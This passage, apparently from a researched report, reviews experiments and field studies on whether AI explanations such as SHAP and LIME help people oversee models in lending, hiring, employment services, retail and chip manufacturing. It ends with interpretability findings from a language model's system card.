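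In their overrides, people who saw gendered words tended to correct against the stereotype by labeling more women as professors, regardless of their actual job. This narrowed the gap between the error rates for men and women. People who saw job-related words labeled more men as professors, including some who were teachers, which widened the gap.

The difference in error rates between two groups can shrink without any drop in the total number of errors, so a smaller difference doesn't by itself show better oversight. Suppose a model mislabels 30 of 100 women professors as teachers, but only 10 of 100 men professors. Suspicious reviewers then change the label from teacher to professor for 12 women, six of whom really are professors. The errors on women professors fall from 30 to 24, and the difference from the men falls from 20 percentage points to 14. The other six women are teachers who now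 have the wrong label, so the total number of errors is the same. Gallaga quotes De-Arteaga as saying that the explanations led to neither better nor fairer decisions. That is a little harsh, because the paper counts the smaller difference in error rates as an improvement in fairness. Its main point is that this improvement depended on which words the software happened to highlight.

### Why a visible sensitive word is a poor sign

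Both models gave the same result for each person in the experiment, so neither model's results were fairer. But participants distrusted the model that highlighted "she" and were reassured by the one that highlighted "research". Job-related words can also indicate gender if men and women tend to describe their work differently, and a list of highlighted words doesn't show this.

Removing a sensitive input can also make outputs worse for the group it was meant to protect. Suppose that men with a two-year gap in employment default in 14% of cases, while women with the same gap, many of whom were at home with small children, default in 4%. If there are equal numbers of each, a model without sex as an input predicts 9% for everyone. A bank that flags scores above 8% would then flag all of these women, even though their default rate is well below the threshold. A model that used sex would predict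 4% for them, and they would not be flagged. That model might well be illegal, but a reviewer who saw sex in its explanation would be wrong to conclude that its scores for women were inaccurate.

Schoeffer and colleagues therefore want explanations to do more than reveal whether a system uses sensitive information. The bank's validators could compare error rates for men and women directly, though a loan officer looking at one file can't. That comparison would have found the same bias in both occupation models without an explanation of any single output.

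Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested an explanation that showed people the AI's bias. Their 48 non-expert online participants decided whether to grant parole. Each person decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's bias by ethnicity. The researchers used each criminal history for both Black and White men and women, so that differences in the records could not explain any difference in how participants treated the groups.

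Participants showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias with the chart than when they decided alone. Much of that improvement could have come from the recommendations, which the researchers had balanced. Adding the chart improved fairness only marginally compared with recommendations alone. The chart's figures came from a random number generator, so they gave no real information about the recommendations. If the chart helped, it was probably by reminding people to watch for bias, and a written reminder might have worked as well. The result is encouraging for warnings about bias, but it can't show that people use accurate information about a model's bias to identify its bad recommendations.

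### Explanations that change what reviewers believe

A list of reasons can also change what a reviewer believes about the world. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied this in *Expl(AI)ned* with an investment game. Each player started with 10 units of money and could keep them or invest them with a borrower. If the borrower repaid, the player's money doubled. Otherwise, the player lost it all. The borrowers were people from an earlier study who had already chosen whether to repay.

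The 607 players saw ten facts about each borrower, such as how patient, competitive or agreeable the person was. They made ten decisions alone, then twenty with an AI's prediction, then the first ten again alone, without being told these were repeats. All players saw the same kind of prediction. According to Bauer and colleagues' supplement, LIME added a bar for each trait for 301 players, green if the trait counted towards repayment and red if it counted against. Nobody learned the outcomes until the end.

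| Share of decisions that earned the most money | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, before using the AI | 60.3% | 60.7% |
| With the AI | 63.1% | 57.5% |
| Alone, afterwards | 62.7% | 56.5% |

The players who saw explanations did worse, and they continued to do worse after the explanations were removed. Much of the harm came from their decisions about very competitive borrowers. Players already suspected such people of keeping the money, and a long red bar in the explanation reinforced that suspicion. For some of these borrowers, other traits outweighed competitiveness and the AI predicted that they would repay. Players with explanations overruled that prediction in 46.5% of cases, compared with 21.2% for players without them. Players with explanations made the right decision in 53.5% of these cases and players without them in 78.9%, which means that overruling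 the prediction was almost always a mistake.

These explanations led people to reject good outputs, whereas most of the explanations in the experiments on reviewers led people to accept bad ones. In both cases people reacted to the part of the explanation that stood out to them. A bank's model might score a loan applicant as safe but show "two months with the current employer" in red below the score. A loan officer who distrusts job-hoppers may then refuse the loan, even though the score already accounts for the new job.

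Explanations were much less effective at correcting a mistaken belief. Before they saw the AI, players gave more weight to agreeableness than to any other trait. LIME showed that agreeableness hardly affected the AI's predictions. Players gave it 44.7% less weight while the bars were visible, but went back to weighting it as they had before when they decided alone.

For a second experiment Bauer and colleagues recruited 153 property experts through a German real estate association. The experts estimated how much a balcony, the city, and the local share of Green voters added to or took from an apartment's asking price per square metre. They then priced eight apartments with no help, with an AI's prediction, or with a prediction and SHAP scores in euros, and finally repeated the first task. The researchers modelled each expert's new belief as a mixture:

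$$\text{new belief}=a\times\text{old belief}+(1-a)\times\text{explanation}$$

A value of *a* near 1 means the expert kept the old belief, and a value near 0 means the expert adopted the explanation. When experts saw SHAP scores, about a quarter of the weight shifted from the old belief to the explanation. An expert who thought a balcony added €200 per square metre and saw an average score of €600 would end up at around €300. On average, the experts changed their estimates by €299 with explanations, compared with €165 with predictions alone and €166 with no help.

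The experts moved about 50% closer to the explanation when it agreed with them about whether a feature raised or lowered the price. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence more readily when it fits what one already thinks. The bias did not appear where the experts had been unsure of their first estimate. The experts also applied their new beliefs to an apartment in Chemnitz, which the AI had not covered. Chemnitz is an eastern city whose housing market is very different from those of Frankfurt and Cologne, where the other apartments were.

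This is a problem for oversight, because a company wants its reviewers to have knowledge that the model lacks. If the bank's model wrongly treats merged employers as new ones, officers who repeatedly see "time with employer" at the top of the list may start to treat a recent start date as a serious warning. Their judgement would then have the same flaw as the model, and they would be less likely to question it, even in files they read without the AI.

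### Confidence and handing work to the AI

Explanations can also affect how well people judge their own ability. In *Expl(AI)ned*, contradicting a firmly held belief did little to change it. *Knowing (Not) to Know*, another pair of experiments, suggests that contradiction can still make people less sure of themselves. In one experiment, 149 German estate agents predicted apartment prices. In the other, 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether people would repay loans. For each case, participants could make the prediction themselves or leave it to an AI, whose answer they didn't see until the end. Some first studied SHAP charts of how the AI generally used each input, with three examples.

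The charts brought people's confidence closer to their performance. With the charts, people handed more cases to the AI and chose those cases better. These effects occurred mainly where the AI's logic differed from their own, because seeing the difference reduced their overconfidence. The charts did not change how people solved the task or their understanding of the AI.

That is a real benefit, and these participants worked in the fields they were tested on. But deciding whether to hand over a case differs from checking the AI's answer, and the same effect can help with one and hurt the other. Suppose the charts show an officer that the bank's model gives great weight to time with employer, which the officer had thought unimportant. The officer may sensibly conclude that the model is better at judging new employees and leave those applications to it, including the nurse's. A bank could reduce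 that risk by having validators check the employment field before officers see such charts.

### From online participants to employees

Chan's experiment shows companies, more clearly than any survey, the difference between having an explanation tool and using it. The explanation was available, free to open and accurate about what the AI had done. More than half of the participants did not open it, and those whose pay depended on repayment were the least willing to look. A manager who checked only whether the explanation panel worked would not have noticed that most participants weren't using it.

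A dollar on Prolific is much less than a loan officer's bonus, though, and employees might avoid explanations more or less often than participants did. Larger bonuses might make them more eager to avoid inconvenient facts. Employees also have supervisors, careers and legal duties. In Harvard Business School AI Institute's *D^3 Associates Spotlight Series*, Chan argues that some people prefer opaque systems because opacity protects them from scrutiny and responsibility, especially where they could face legal trouble. An anonymous participant has little reason to seek that protection. On the other hand, an employee whose software records every click may open explanations to avoid blame, and the penalties in Chan's experiment suggest that colleagues would judge deliberate ignorance severely.

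Chan's participants also made only one lending decision and could finish it without learning how the AI used race. An officer who handles 40 files a week will see enough explanations to know roughly what they contain, so staying ignorant becomes difficult, but the officer can also decide on each file that the explanation isn't worth the time. Many lenders also keep race and sex out of their models, so their explanations would seldom show an explicit penalty for being a woman. The purely financial version of the experiment suggests that officers may feel little need to avoid a list of incomes and debts.

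Professional experience doesn't seem to remove the other problems. The property experts in Bauer and colleagues' second experiment still absorbed the AI's logic selectively. In a study described by the EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. They followed the advice just as readily whether or not the AI had been designed to be fair. None of these professionals had to answer to an employer for their decisions, so the results are better evidence about expertise than about accountability.

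A bank could use its software logs to compare how often officers open the explanation panel when their bonus depends on lending and when it doesn't. Officers on the two pay schemes may handle different loans, so it would be better to change the scheme for a random half of the branches. The bank could also display the explanation by default, though officers could still ignore it. Altiorem's summary mentions giving auditors access to explanations. That would suit the bank's validators, as long as their pay doesn't depend on how many loans the model approves.

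## Field studies of explanations in working organisations

Some researchers have studied explanations among employees doing their ordinary jobs. These employees know the work better than most online participants and are affected by the results. But researchers control less in a working company than in an online experiment, so two groups of staff may differ in more than the explanations they see. Field experiments are also rare, as Deng and colleagues' review showed.

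### Stock allocation at a fashion company

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, an October 2022 working paper by DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, compares two algorithms at a large fashion company. The algorithms gave recommendations to allocators, the employees who decide how many of each product to send to each store. Stores lose sales when they run out of a handbag, and excess stock in one store could have been sold in another. Brown's article for MIT Sloan, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade.

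For half of the decisions, allocators received advice from an interpretable algorithm, a weighted average of sales over the previous three weeks. For example, if the weights were 50%, 30% and 20%, and a store had sold 10, 6 and 4 bags in those weeks, starting with the most recent, the forecast would be 5 + 1.8 + 0.8 = 7.6 bags. An allocator could redo this sum. For the other half, the advice came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of data and information such as promotions and holidays. Its patterns were too complex for the allocators to follow. Both algorithms gave advice that conflicted with the allocators' first judgements.

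The allocators accepted the uninterpretable model's advice more often and made better decisions when they used it. When the two models performed about equally well, overruling the interpretable one led to more frequent stockouts, fewer items sold and lower revenue.

To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with ten decision makers, two managers and two developers. They concluded that the interpretable algorithm encouraged "overconfident troubleshooting". When its advice looked odd, allocators looked at how it had reached the number, made up a story about what had gone wrong, and overruled it. An allocator who sees a recommendation of 7.6 bags might remember that a tour group visited the store last week, decide that the 10 sales were a fluke, and send 5 bags instead of 8. That is plausible, but sales of 4, 6 and then 10 may also mean that demand is growing. Allocators could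 not troubleshoot the other model in this way because they couldn't see its rules.

The interviews suggested a second reason. The allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the uninterpretable model. Since they couldn't judge the model themselves, they relied on the judgement of people who knew their work. DeStefano and colleagues call this "social proofing".

This second reason makes the experiment harder to interpret. The two algorithms differed in how easy they were to follow, in the data they used and in which colleagues vouched for them. An allocator who knows that a three-week average ignores holidays has a good reason to doubt it in December, and that doubt is not overconfidence. Brown reports that the researchers attribute the higher acceptance to the combination of opacity and peer involvement. To isolate the effect of interpretability, the company would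 have to give all allocators the same forecasts from the same developers and show the formula to only half of them.

The worse sales are still a warning for a bank that replaces a complex model with a scorecard. A loan officer who can follow the calculation can also find more reasons to disagree with it, and some of those reasons will be bad. The bank could reduce this risk by asking officers who override a score to record a fact that the model lacks, such as the hospital merger, and not only an argument that the points are wrong.

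### Trust in predictions of late payments

Carter and Hersh (2022), in *Explainable AI Helps Bridge the AI Skills Gap*, worked with a large bank to predict whether the final payout of a loan would be late. They put the predictions in a dashboard and surveyed 685 analysts, managers and other employees before and after showing it to them. A random selection of managers and analysts also saw explanations, which used Shapley values to break down the reasons for a predicted delay and included information on how well the model performed.

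Bank staff who saw the explanatory charts found the model's predictions more useful but felt they understood them less. The charts may have confused them, or may have shown them that the model was more complicated than they had assumed, in which case feeling less sure was reasonable. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, seeing a model's logic also made professionals less overconfident. Asking staff how well they understood the predictions cannot distinguish between these possibilities, but testing their understanding could.

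Senior managers and people less familiar with AI were more reluctant to trust the predictions. Carter and Hersh found some evidence that explanations had a stronger effect on these groups. Their earlier abstract, *Will AI Accelerate the Intra-Firm Digital Divide?*, made the much stronger claim that explanations made reluctant groups five to seven times more likely to trust the predictions, although trust among all staff rose by only 4.5%.

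A fivefold increase can be small in absolute terms. If 60% of all staff trusted the predictions without explanations, a rise of 4.5% would bring the figure to 62.7%. If reluctant employees made up a third of the staff and nobody else changed their minds, trust among them would have risen by about 8 percentage points. A fivefold increase would then mean a rise from about 2% to about 10%, leaving nine in ten of them unconvinced. The December 2022 abstract omits both figures, so the more cautious wording is safer to rely on.

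Carter and Hersh present reluctance mainly as a gap in skills that explanations could help close. For oversight, some reluctance is useful, especially among senior managers, who may have the authority to stop relying on a model. If the dashboard wrongly predicts that a payout will be on time, a manager who trusts it may not chase the missing paperwork. The study measured what people thought of the predictions, so it can't show whether those who became more trusting did so when the predictions were correct.

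Employees also trusted the predictions more when the loan was complex, perhaps because people are less confident in their own judgement of hard cases. The fashion allocators likewise relied on the opaque model when they felt uncertain. But a complex loan may also be hard for the model, and readers can't tell whether it is from an explanation that only lists the most important inputs.

The explanation group saw the model's performance figures as well as the Shapley breakdowns. If the performance figures caused the change in perceived usefulness, the bank could get the same effect by showing an accuracy rate beside each prediction, without buying an explanation tool.

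### Risk scores at a public employment service

The most informative field trial took place at a public employment service in the European Union, where counsellors must rate each newly registered person's risk of remaining unemployed for a year or more as low, medium or high. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) gave counsellors a model's rating and tested whether SHAP explanations improved their decisions. The paper does not name the country, but the counsellors' screens were in Portuguese, and *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) describes a system with the same purpose at Portugal's employment service, the IEFP.

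Six job centres took part from October 2019 to June 2020. All the counsellors saw the model's rating and the probability behind it. The 79 counsellors at three randomly chosen centres also saw six of the model's 95 inputs as an explanation, while the 77 at the other three centres saw no explanation. For a high rating, the inputs shown were the six that had raised the risk most. For a low rating, they were the six that had lowered it most, and for a medium rating, three of each.

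The counsellors then kept the rating or replaced it with their own, and recorded their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. In December 2021, the researchers collected data on who had become long-term unemployed. Lenders have no comparable data on the applicants they refuse. The counsellors had to run the model at every registration, so the trial can't show how many would have opened an explanation by choice.

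An earlier analysis of the trial found that explanations slightly increased the counsellors' confidence and had a negligible effect on the quality of their decisions. Wan and colleagues looked for cases in which the explanations mattered more, and found that they did when the model contradicted what counsellors believed.

The counsellors' ratings most clearly contradicted the model on college education. The model associated a degree with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, while counsellors who saw no explanations tended to lower the risk rating of people with degrees. Wan and colleagues took 5,728 cases that the model had rated high-risk and compared those where college education was among the six inputs listed in the explanation with those where it was not. For counsellors who saw no explanations, they worked out which inputs would have been listed.

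The table adds up their published estimates to show how explanations changed the accuracy of the final rating, in percentage points.

| Cases the model rated high | College education not on the list | College education on the list |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | −3.5 | −13.9 |
| Counsellor kept the rating | −2.4 | −7.3 |
| Counsellor overrode the rating | +2.3 | −19.2 |

Explanations that listed college education made decisions much less accurate, mainly when counsellors overrode the model. Wan and colleagues think the surprising input took up too much of the counsellors' attention. A counsellor who reads that a degree raised someone's risk may find this absurd and lower the rating, without giving enough thought to the person's age or time out of work. Players in Bauer and colleagues' investment game made a similar mistake when they overruled good predictions because of a red bar for competitiveness.

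The counsellors' belief about degrees was not simply wrong, though. Overriding a high rating is correct only if the person finds work within a year, so the accuracy of these overrides is the share of overridden ratings that were wrong. Among counsellors who saw no explanations, overrides were generally 43 percentage points less accurate than kept ratings with the same risk score. Unless more than 93% of the kept ratings were right, most of these overrides replaced a right rating with a wrong one.

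When college education would have been on the list, the difference was only 16 points for counsellors without explanations, so they were better at choosing which of these ratings to override than they were in other cases. With explanations, the difference grew to 27 points. Showing counsellors the input they disagreed with seems to have worsened a judgement they had been making fairly well.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. When college education was on the list and the counsellor kept the high rating, explanations raised confidence by about 0.17 points on the five-point scale but did not improve accuracy. An earlier paper on the same trial, *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022), found that explanations also raised confidence when they listed inputs that counsellors already considered important. A list with at least four of these inputs, rather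 than none, raised confidence by 0.28 points more in the explanation group than in the other group. The effect shrank to 0.03 when the comparison included cases with one or two such inputs.

Explanations can make a biased override harder to notice. The characteristics that tended to make counsellors raise a rating included coming from outside the EU or from a Portuguese-speaking African country, and having left school after ninth grade. Explanations that listed at least two such characteristics made counsellors more confident in raising the rating. Nationality may have contributed to the model's output without justifying a further increase, but a counsellor who sees it on the list could easily take it as confirmation that the rating should go up. Wan and colleagues warn against reading a SHAP list as a description of what causes unemployment.

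The size of these effects is uncertain. The random draw assigned whole job centres, and there are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six. Even if explanations had no effect, the draw had a 1 in 20 chance of picking the division with the largest difference. The published significance tests make the evidence look much stronger than this because they are based on thousands of individual cases. A difference between the centres could explain the main result only if it particularly affected cases with college education, but with six centres this is possible.

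The pandemic also began halfway through the trial and changed which people could find work. Wan and colleagues adjusted for the quarter in which each person registered, but the pandemic may have affected some groups more than others. The ratings may also have influenced the outcomes. If a counsellor kept a high rating and the person got a training place and then a job, a sensible rating would appear in the data as an error.

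The counsellors never learned which of their ratings were right. Wan and colleagues recommend giving them this feedback and telling them why the model might associate a degree with a higher risk. Berger and colleagues' reanalysis also suggests that explanations work better with feedback. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement would improve decisions if employees had useful information that the model lacked, as the loan officer did about the hospital merger. But they argue that an organisation can't know in advance whether disagreement will help.

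### Explaining loan decisions that staff cannot change

Unlike the allocators and counsellors, loan consultants at a large German bank could not overrule the AI. In *'Let Me Explain'*, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025) studied the bank, which has about 135,000 employees, between January 2019 and January 2025. Mayer spent about 31 days observing the consultants' work and held interviews and informal conversations with 55 consultants and 15 customers.

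Before 2017 the consultants had considerable freedom and could, for example, approve a borderline application at a higher interest rate. In 2017 the bank's management handed the decision to an AI tool, hoping for more consistent decisions and fewer defaults. The consultants now enter the customer's data and click "make a decision". If the tool rejects the application, it produces a page of bullet points with the reasons, which the consultants are supposed to use when they explain the rejection.

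Many consultants found these reasons baffling. One described a customer with an above-average income and no debts whom the tool had rejected for an "unstable financial situation". Consultants also feared that customers would see no point in visiting a branch if the computer made the decisions. They therefore didn't show customers the page, often by not turning the screen towards them, and gave their own reasons instead. One consultant found it convenient to blame new income thresholds on inflation or the currency market because customers couldn't check.

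In one meeting Mayer observed, a consultant blamed a rejection on a problem in the customer's credit history. The customer was surprised and said there were no outstanding debts, but the consultant insisted there must be an entry the customer didn't know about. Customers rarely pressed the point because they assumed the consultant knew best, and some decided to try another bank. Since most customers came in for a loan only once every few years, the consultants seldom found out when an explanation had failed to convince someone.

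This practice removes one of the few ways a bank could discover a fault. If the nurse in the example had applied at such a bank, the page might have listed "recent change of employer", which she could have corrected immediately. A consultant who instead told her that inflation had raised the income threshold would have hidden the only clue from the person best able to recognise the mistake.

Staff sometimes read the output of the bank's explanation tool, but even a consultant who recognised the mistake could not have overridden the decision. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the consultants lacked the power to change the system's effects, and this seems to have weakened their intention to look for errors as well. They put their effort into making the decisions sound reasonable.

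The study can't show how many of the rejections were wrong. A consultant's surprise is weak evidence of an error, because the tool may have found a real risk that the consultant missed. Other banks may have handled the change differently. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler had earlier studied a similar arrangement. According to the science news service idw, they interviewed 60 loan consultants in 2019 who had to justify decisions they could neither alter nor reject, and found that this significantly affected how the consultants saw their professional role.

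Mayer and colleagues compared the bank with two other companies where AI had also taken over a decision that employees used to make. At a plant-breeding company with about 3,000 employees, machines took over sorting good seeds from bad and worked too quickly for anyone to intervene. The seed sorters at first behaved like the loan consultants. When supply chain managers asked why the machine had rejected so many seeds, the sorters blamed colour or size, even if the model had used other features.

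But the managers asked more questions, because they needed to know which country each batch would suit. The sorters began to study the machine's images and ran small projects to see which features went with poor growth in the field. They could then tell a manager, for instance, that uneven levels of chlorophyll might mean uneven germination. The sorters also sometimes learned whether the machine had been right. One described disagreeing with it and later hearing from buyers that the seed was good.

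The third company, a consumer goods firm with more than 200,000 employees, used AI to choose which job candidates to interview. Senior managers had long doubted the recruiters' judgement, so the recruiters welcomed the AI's personality scores as objective evidence and displayed them prominently. When managers complained that a score of 59 meant nothing to them, the recruiters worked with developers for four months on a clearer report. The new report compared each candidate with high- and low-performing employees and suggested interview questions about the candidate's weaker traits.

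The managers liked the new report, and one cited a candidate's top score as a reason to hire her despite doubts about her motivation. The recruiters saw this as a success. The report was persuasive, but that doesn't mean the scores predicted job performance. If a score is inaccurate, presenting it more clearly could make it harder for a manager to trust well-founded doubts.

*Crediting Humans* (2025), a study of consumer lending, distinguishes a corrective role, in which a person can correct the system's recommendation, from an interface role, in which a person helps others to interact with the system. The German loan consultants had only the interface role. By contrast, HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, describes risk analysts who review loan applications and make the final decision when an automated system gives an ambiguous "yellow" signal. An explanation could help these analysts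 change the outcome.

BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, reports that some institutions fully automate decisions on instalment loans. It found no fully automated procedures for building loans, partly because valuing property requires expert judgement. For instalment loans, employees are mostly involved only when the client is new, and they may then record the credit rating and enter the terms in the contract. A bank that counts its branch staff as human oversight of these loans should therefore check whether they can change the decision.

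### Following good advice and catching bad advice

Accepting more of the model's advice improved results at the fashion company, but the allocators may not have become better at noticing bad advice. Like the invented bank's reviewers, they could make more good choices just by accepting more advice from a mostly good model, even if they caught fewer of its errors. Sales figures from a period when the model was mostly right are therefore weak evidence of how well employees would protect the company if a data error made much of the advice bad.

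Carter and Hersh's trust ratings have the same limitation. Mayer and colleagues studied acceptance by customers or managers, which is even less closely related to catching errors. Of the four main studies here, only Wan and colleagues' trial provides direct evidence on catching bad advice, because it compares overrides with what later happened to each person. Even so, the accuracy of overrides is different from the share of errors caught.

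Suppose two job centres each receive 1,000 high ratings, 300 of which are wrong. Counsellors at the first centre override 200 ratings, 80 of which are wrong. Counsellors at the second override 50, 30 of which are wrong. The second centre's overrides are more accurate, at 60% compared with 40%, but they catch only 10% of the wrong ratings, compared with 27% at the first. If missed errors do serious harm, the first centre's oversight may be better, even though its counsellors also override 120 correct ratings.

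An employment service could calculate both figures from records like those in the trial. It would count how many of the wrong high ratings the counsellors had overridden, then compare centres with and without explanations. The experiments with factory workers and radiologists did report the share of wrong outputs that people overruled, but they used a fixed set of test images instead of cases from their daily work.

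Other field experiments have studied whether human intervention helps, without testing explanations. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), researchers worked with a large European savings bank to produce investment advice with and without a human banker, and found that giving the banker the final say did not make the advice worse. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) found in two large experiments that human changes to an algorithm's prices could reduce profits, but that the quality of the changes varied widely. An average effect near zero can therefore include some employees who correct errors and others who introduce new ones, and a company that counted only overrides could not tell them apart.

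*Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) describes research with more than 1,200 managers. When the researchers presented the AI as an employee, the managers identified 18% fewer errors. They also assigned 9 percentage points less of the responsibility for errors to individual people and 8 points more to the AI.

The study varied how the researchers described the AI, not whether it explained its work. The result still matters to companies that name an agent and let it explain its decisions in the first person, since this could encourage managers to treat it as a colleague responsible for its own mistakes. A company could test this by planting the same errors in its agents' drafts and presenting the explanations to some managers as a colleague's comments and to others as a plain log. Planting the errors would also avoid a problem in the employment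 trial, where a high rating could look wrong because the counsellor's help had worked.

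## Cases in which explanations informed a decision about the system itself

When an explanation leads a bank to fix its employment field, every later applicant with the same problem benefits. A single explanation could therefore justify the cost of a tool that most officers ignore, as long as the explanation reaches someone who can change the system.

### Finding bad machines in a chip factory

*Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel, 2022) studies a production line at Hitachi ABB in Lenzburg, Switzerland, where the factory makes transistor chips from silicon wafers. Each batch goes through 200 steps, and the factory tests the chips only at the end, then scraps the bad ones. When many chips fail, engineers have to work out which of the steps caused the failures.

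The researchers had records of 1,197 batches, or about 1.8 million chips, with 3,614 measurements such as gas pressure and number of scratches. They trained a tree-based model to predict each batch's yield, the share of chips that pass. To keep its real yields confidential, the company rescaled them so that the worst batch scored 0 and the best 100, with an average of 82.1.

SHAP scored how much each measurement contributed to each prediction, and the researchers added up the scores for each production step. For 159 of the 200 steps, the total was close to zero. Two steps that stood out were an implantation step, which adds impurities to the silicon to change how it conducts electricity, and an etching step, which removes material from the surface. Engineers couldn't set the measurements in these steps directly, but they thought the readings might depend on which machine did the work. The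 SHAP scores supported this, with one etching machine averaging +1.6 points and another −13.5.

Hitachi ABB then ran an experiment on a new batch of 24 wafers. It divided them into four groups of six and sent each group through either the best or the worst machine at each of the two steps. All other steps were identical.

| Implantation machine | Etching machine | Yield score |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | Worst | 38.2 |
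| Best | Worst | 50.6 |
| Worst | Best | 85.7 |
| Best | Best | 86.0 |

The choice of etching machine made a very large difference. Production experts at the company suggested that this was because one type of etching machine has a loading mechanism that scratches the wafer in four places. They also thought that two of the implantation machines shed particles onto the wafers. The experts had used SHAP to find which machines to examine, but it did not identify these physical causes.

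The gain of almost 48 points overstates the improvement the factory could expect, because it had not been sending every wafer through the two worst machines. The company therefore also compared the best group with the average of its earlier batches and reported a 21.7% fall in yield loss. This figure is much less reliable than the experimental result. It corresponds to a rise from 82.1 to 86.0 on the rescaled measure, and the standard deviation between ordinary batches was 12.3, so a single batch could easily have scored 86 without any change of machine.

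The SHAP ranking would also have misled a manager who could make only one change. It placed implantation above etching, but changing only the implantation machine raised the score by 12.4 points, while changing only the etching machine raised it by 47.5. Senoner and colleagues explain that the ranking covers all past batches, and the factory had used the bad implantation machines more often than the bad etching machines. That is reasonable for ranking past problems, but a manager choosing a change needs to know how much each option would raise the score.

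The researchers also tried simpler, interpretable models on the same data. A standard linear model gave weight to one implantation measurement and none to etching, and a decision tree wrongly indicated that the worst etching machine did no harm. Both missed a fault that the complex model with a post-hoc explanation found, which counts against always preferring an interpretable model such as a scorecard.

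After the experiment, the company applied the method to a second chip product and changed two etching steps that its usual methods, correlation analysis and expert knowledge, had not identified. Yield loss fell by 51.3% between February–June and July–August 2020. Unlike the experiment, this change had no comparison group, and the company had picked the product because its yield was unusually low. Products picked for unusually low yield often improve anyway, so the 51.3% probably includes some improvement that would have happened without SHAP.

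In both cases the engineers used SHAP to improve production more than to oversee a model. The model made no decisions about chips, and nobody was looking for errors in it. If it had been wrong about the etching machines, the experiment on 24 wafers would have exposed the mistake. A bank that acts on an explanation of its credit model can rarely test the explanation so easily, although it could correct the employment dates for a random half of the affected applicants and compare how well the scores predict default in each half.

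### Faults that an attribution can't find

An attribution method can attribute a result to an input only if the input varies. Senoner and colleagues give the example of an oven that always runs at the wrong temperature. Every product comes out badly, but the data contain no good temperature for comparison, so the method would not identify the oven as the problem. The payslip fault was detectable because it affected only some applicants. If the bank's software had recorded two months of employment for everyone, the model would have ignored the field and it would not have appeared in any explanation.

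*Wafer Defect Root Cause Analysis with Partial Trajectory Regression* (2025) raises further doubts about using Shapley values in chip factories. The method treats the measurements as an unordered list, although each production step works on the result of the previous ones. It also doesn't account for how far a reading is from its normal state, which is usually the first thing an engineer wants to know about a defect. These weaknesses didn't prevent the discovery at Hitachi ABB, but they could matter more where a fault builds up over several steps.

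*AI Explainability 360* (2021), an account of an IBM toolkit by its developers, describes another chip manufacturer that wanted a model its engineers could understand. The manufacturer was estimating chip quality during etching because direct measurement took days and needed equipment costing millions of dollars. The developers used a complex neural network to help train a small decision tree, which improved the tree's performance by about 13%. The most important inputs were certain pressures and acid concentrations, and the time since the last cleaning. An engineer began to control some of these inputs more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%.

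That may have been worth a lot of money in this industry. But the account has no comparison group, and engineers who start watching a process closely may improve it in several ways. Even without a model, someone with experience of the process might have suggested cleaning the equipment more often.

### Dutch media organisations

Staff at a Dutch public broadcaster had less influence over the system they were discussing than the engineers at Hitachi ABB, who could reroute the wafers once managers agreed. Harbers, Hajri and Stembert worked with the broadcaster while it was adding personalised recommendations to its website (*Responsible AI in Practice*, 2024). The broadcaster wanted to suggest programmes that viewers would like, but also to expose them to a variety of views.

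The researchers built four prototypes that balanced these aims differently. One matched all its recommendations to the viewer's interests. Another varied the genre, the age of the programme and the organisation that made it, which matters in the Netherlands because many of these organisations have a political or religious identity. The researchers then showed six employees, including developers and content curators, the programmes each prototype might recommend. This explained a design choice to them before anyone had built the system, when changing it would have been easiest.

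The employees said they gained new insights from the prototypes, but they did not choose between the prototypes. They talked about the shortage of time, money and data, then about bureaucracy, and kept raising new complications. Harbers and colleagues interpret this as a way of avoiding a difficult ethical choice. That may be unfair, because the employees also pointed out that nobody in the session had the power to decide. If so, the explanation worked, but the researchers needed participants who could make the decision.

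*Responsible AI in Media Organizations* (Harbers, Horsman and colleagues, 2025) reports four case studies at three Dutch media organisations. In each, researchers applied an ethical tool to an AI application. Ethical tools include anything meant to help people design or use AI responsibly, not only explainability tools. People had to select tools for the particular problem, adapt them and sometimes develop parts themselves. The organisations also needed staff who were aware of AI ethics and knew how to reduce the problems they found, and governance that supported those staff.

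Explainability tools probably need similar adaptation. A validator's chart might rank a field called "emp_start_2" near the top. The head of lending will see the payslip fault only if someone explains that the software guesses this date from the employer's name. The bank also needs a rule about who must act on the finding, or the chart may lead only to more discussion. These case studies examine how to get tools into use, so they can't show how many faults the adapted tools would correct.

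### What developers find inside their models

Developers of language models can examine a model's internal activity before releasing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes several such investigations. In a system card, a developer describes a model's abilities, the tests it ran on the model and the risks it found.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one example, the model replied in Russian to a writer who was drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room. Anthropic's researchers used an "activation oracle", a version of the model that they had trained to describe internal activity in words. Its description mentioned Russian at the word "next", before the writer had mentioned vodka, which suggests that the vodka was not what first led the model to Russian. A few words later, it described the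 message as broken English, probably translated from Russian. A second method also found activity associated with Russia beginning at "next".

The model therefore seems to have guessed the writer's nationality from the phrasing, which should not have determined the language of the reply. The researchers found the same pattern in four other conversations, each with a different language. The model had switched languages in all five, so they can't show how often it makes such a guess and still answers in English. Anthropic reports the switching only in earlier versions, but does not credit this analysis with ending it.

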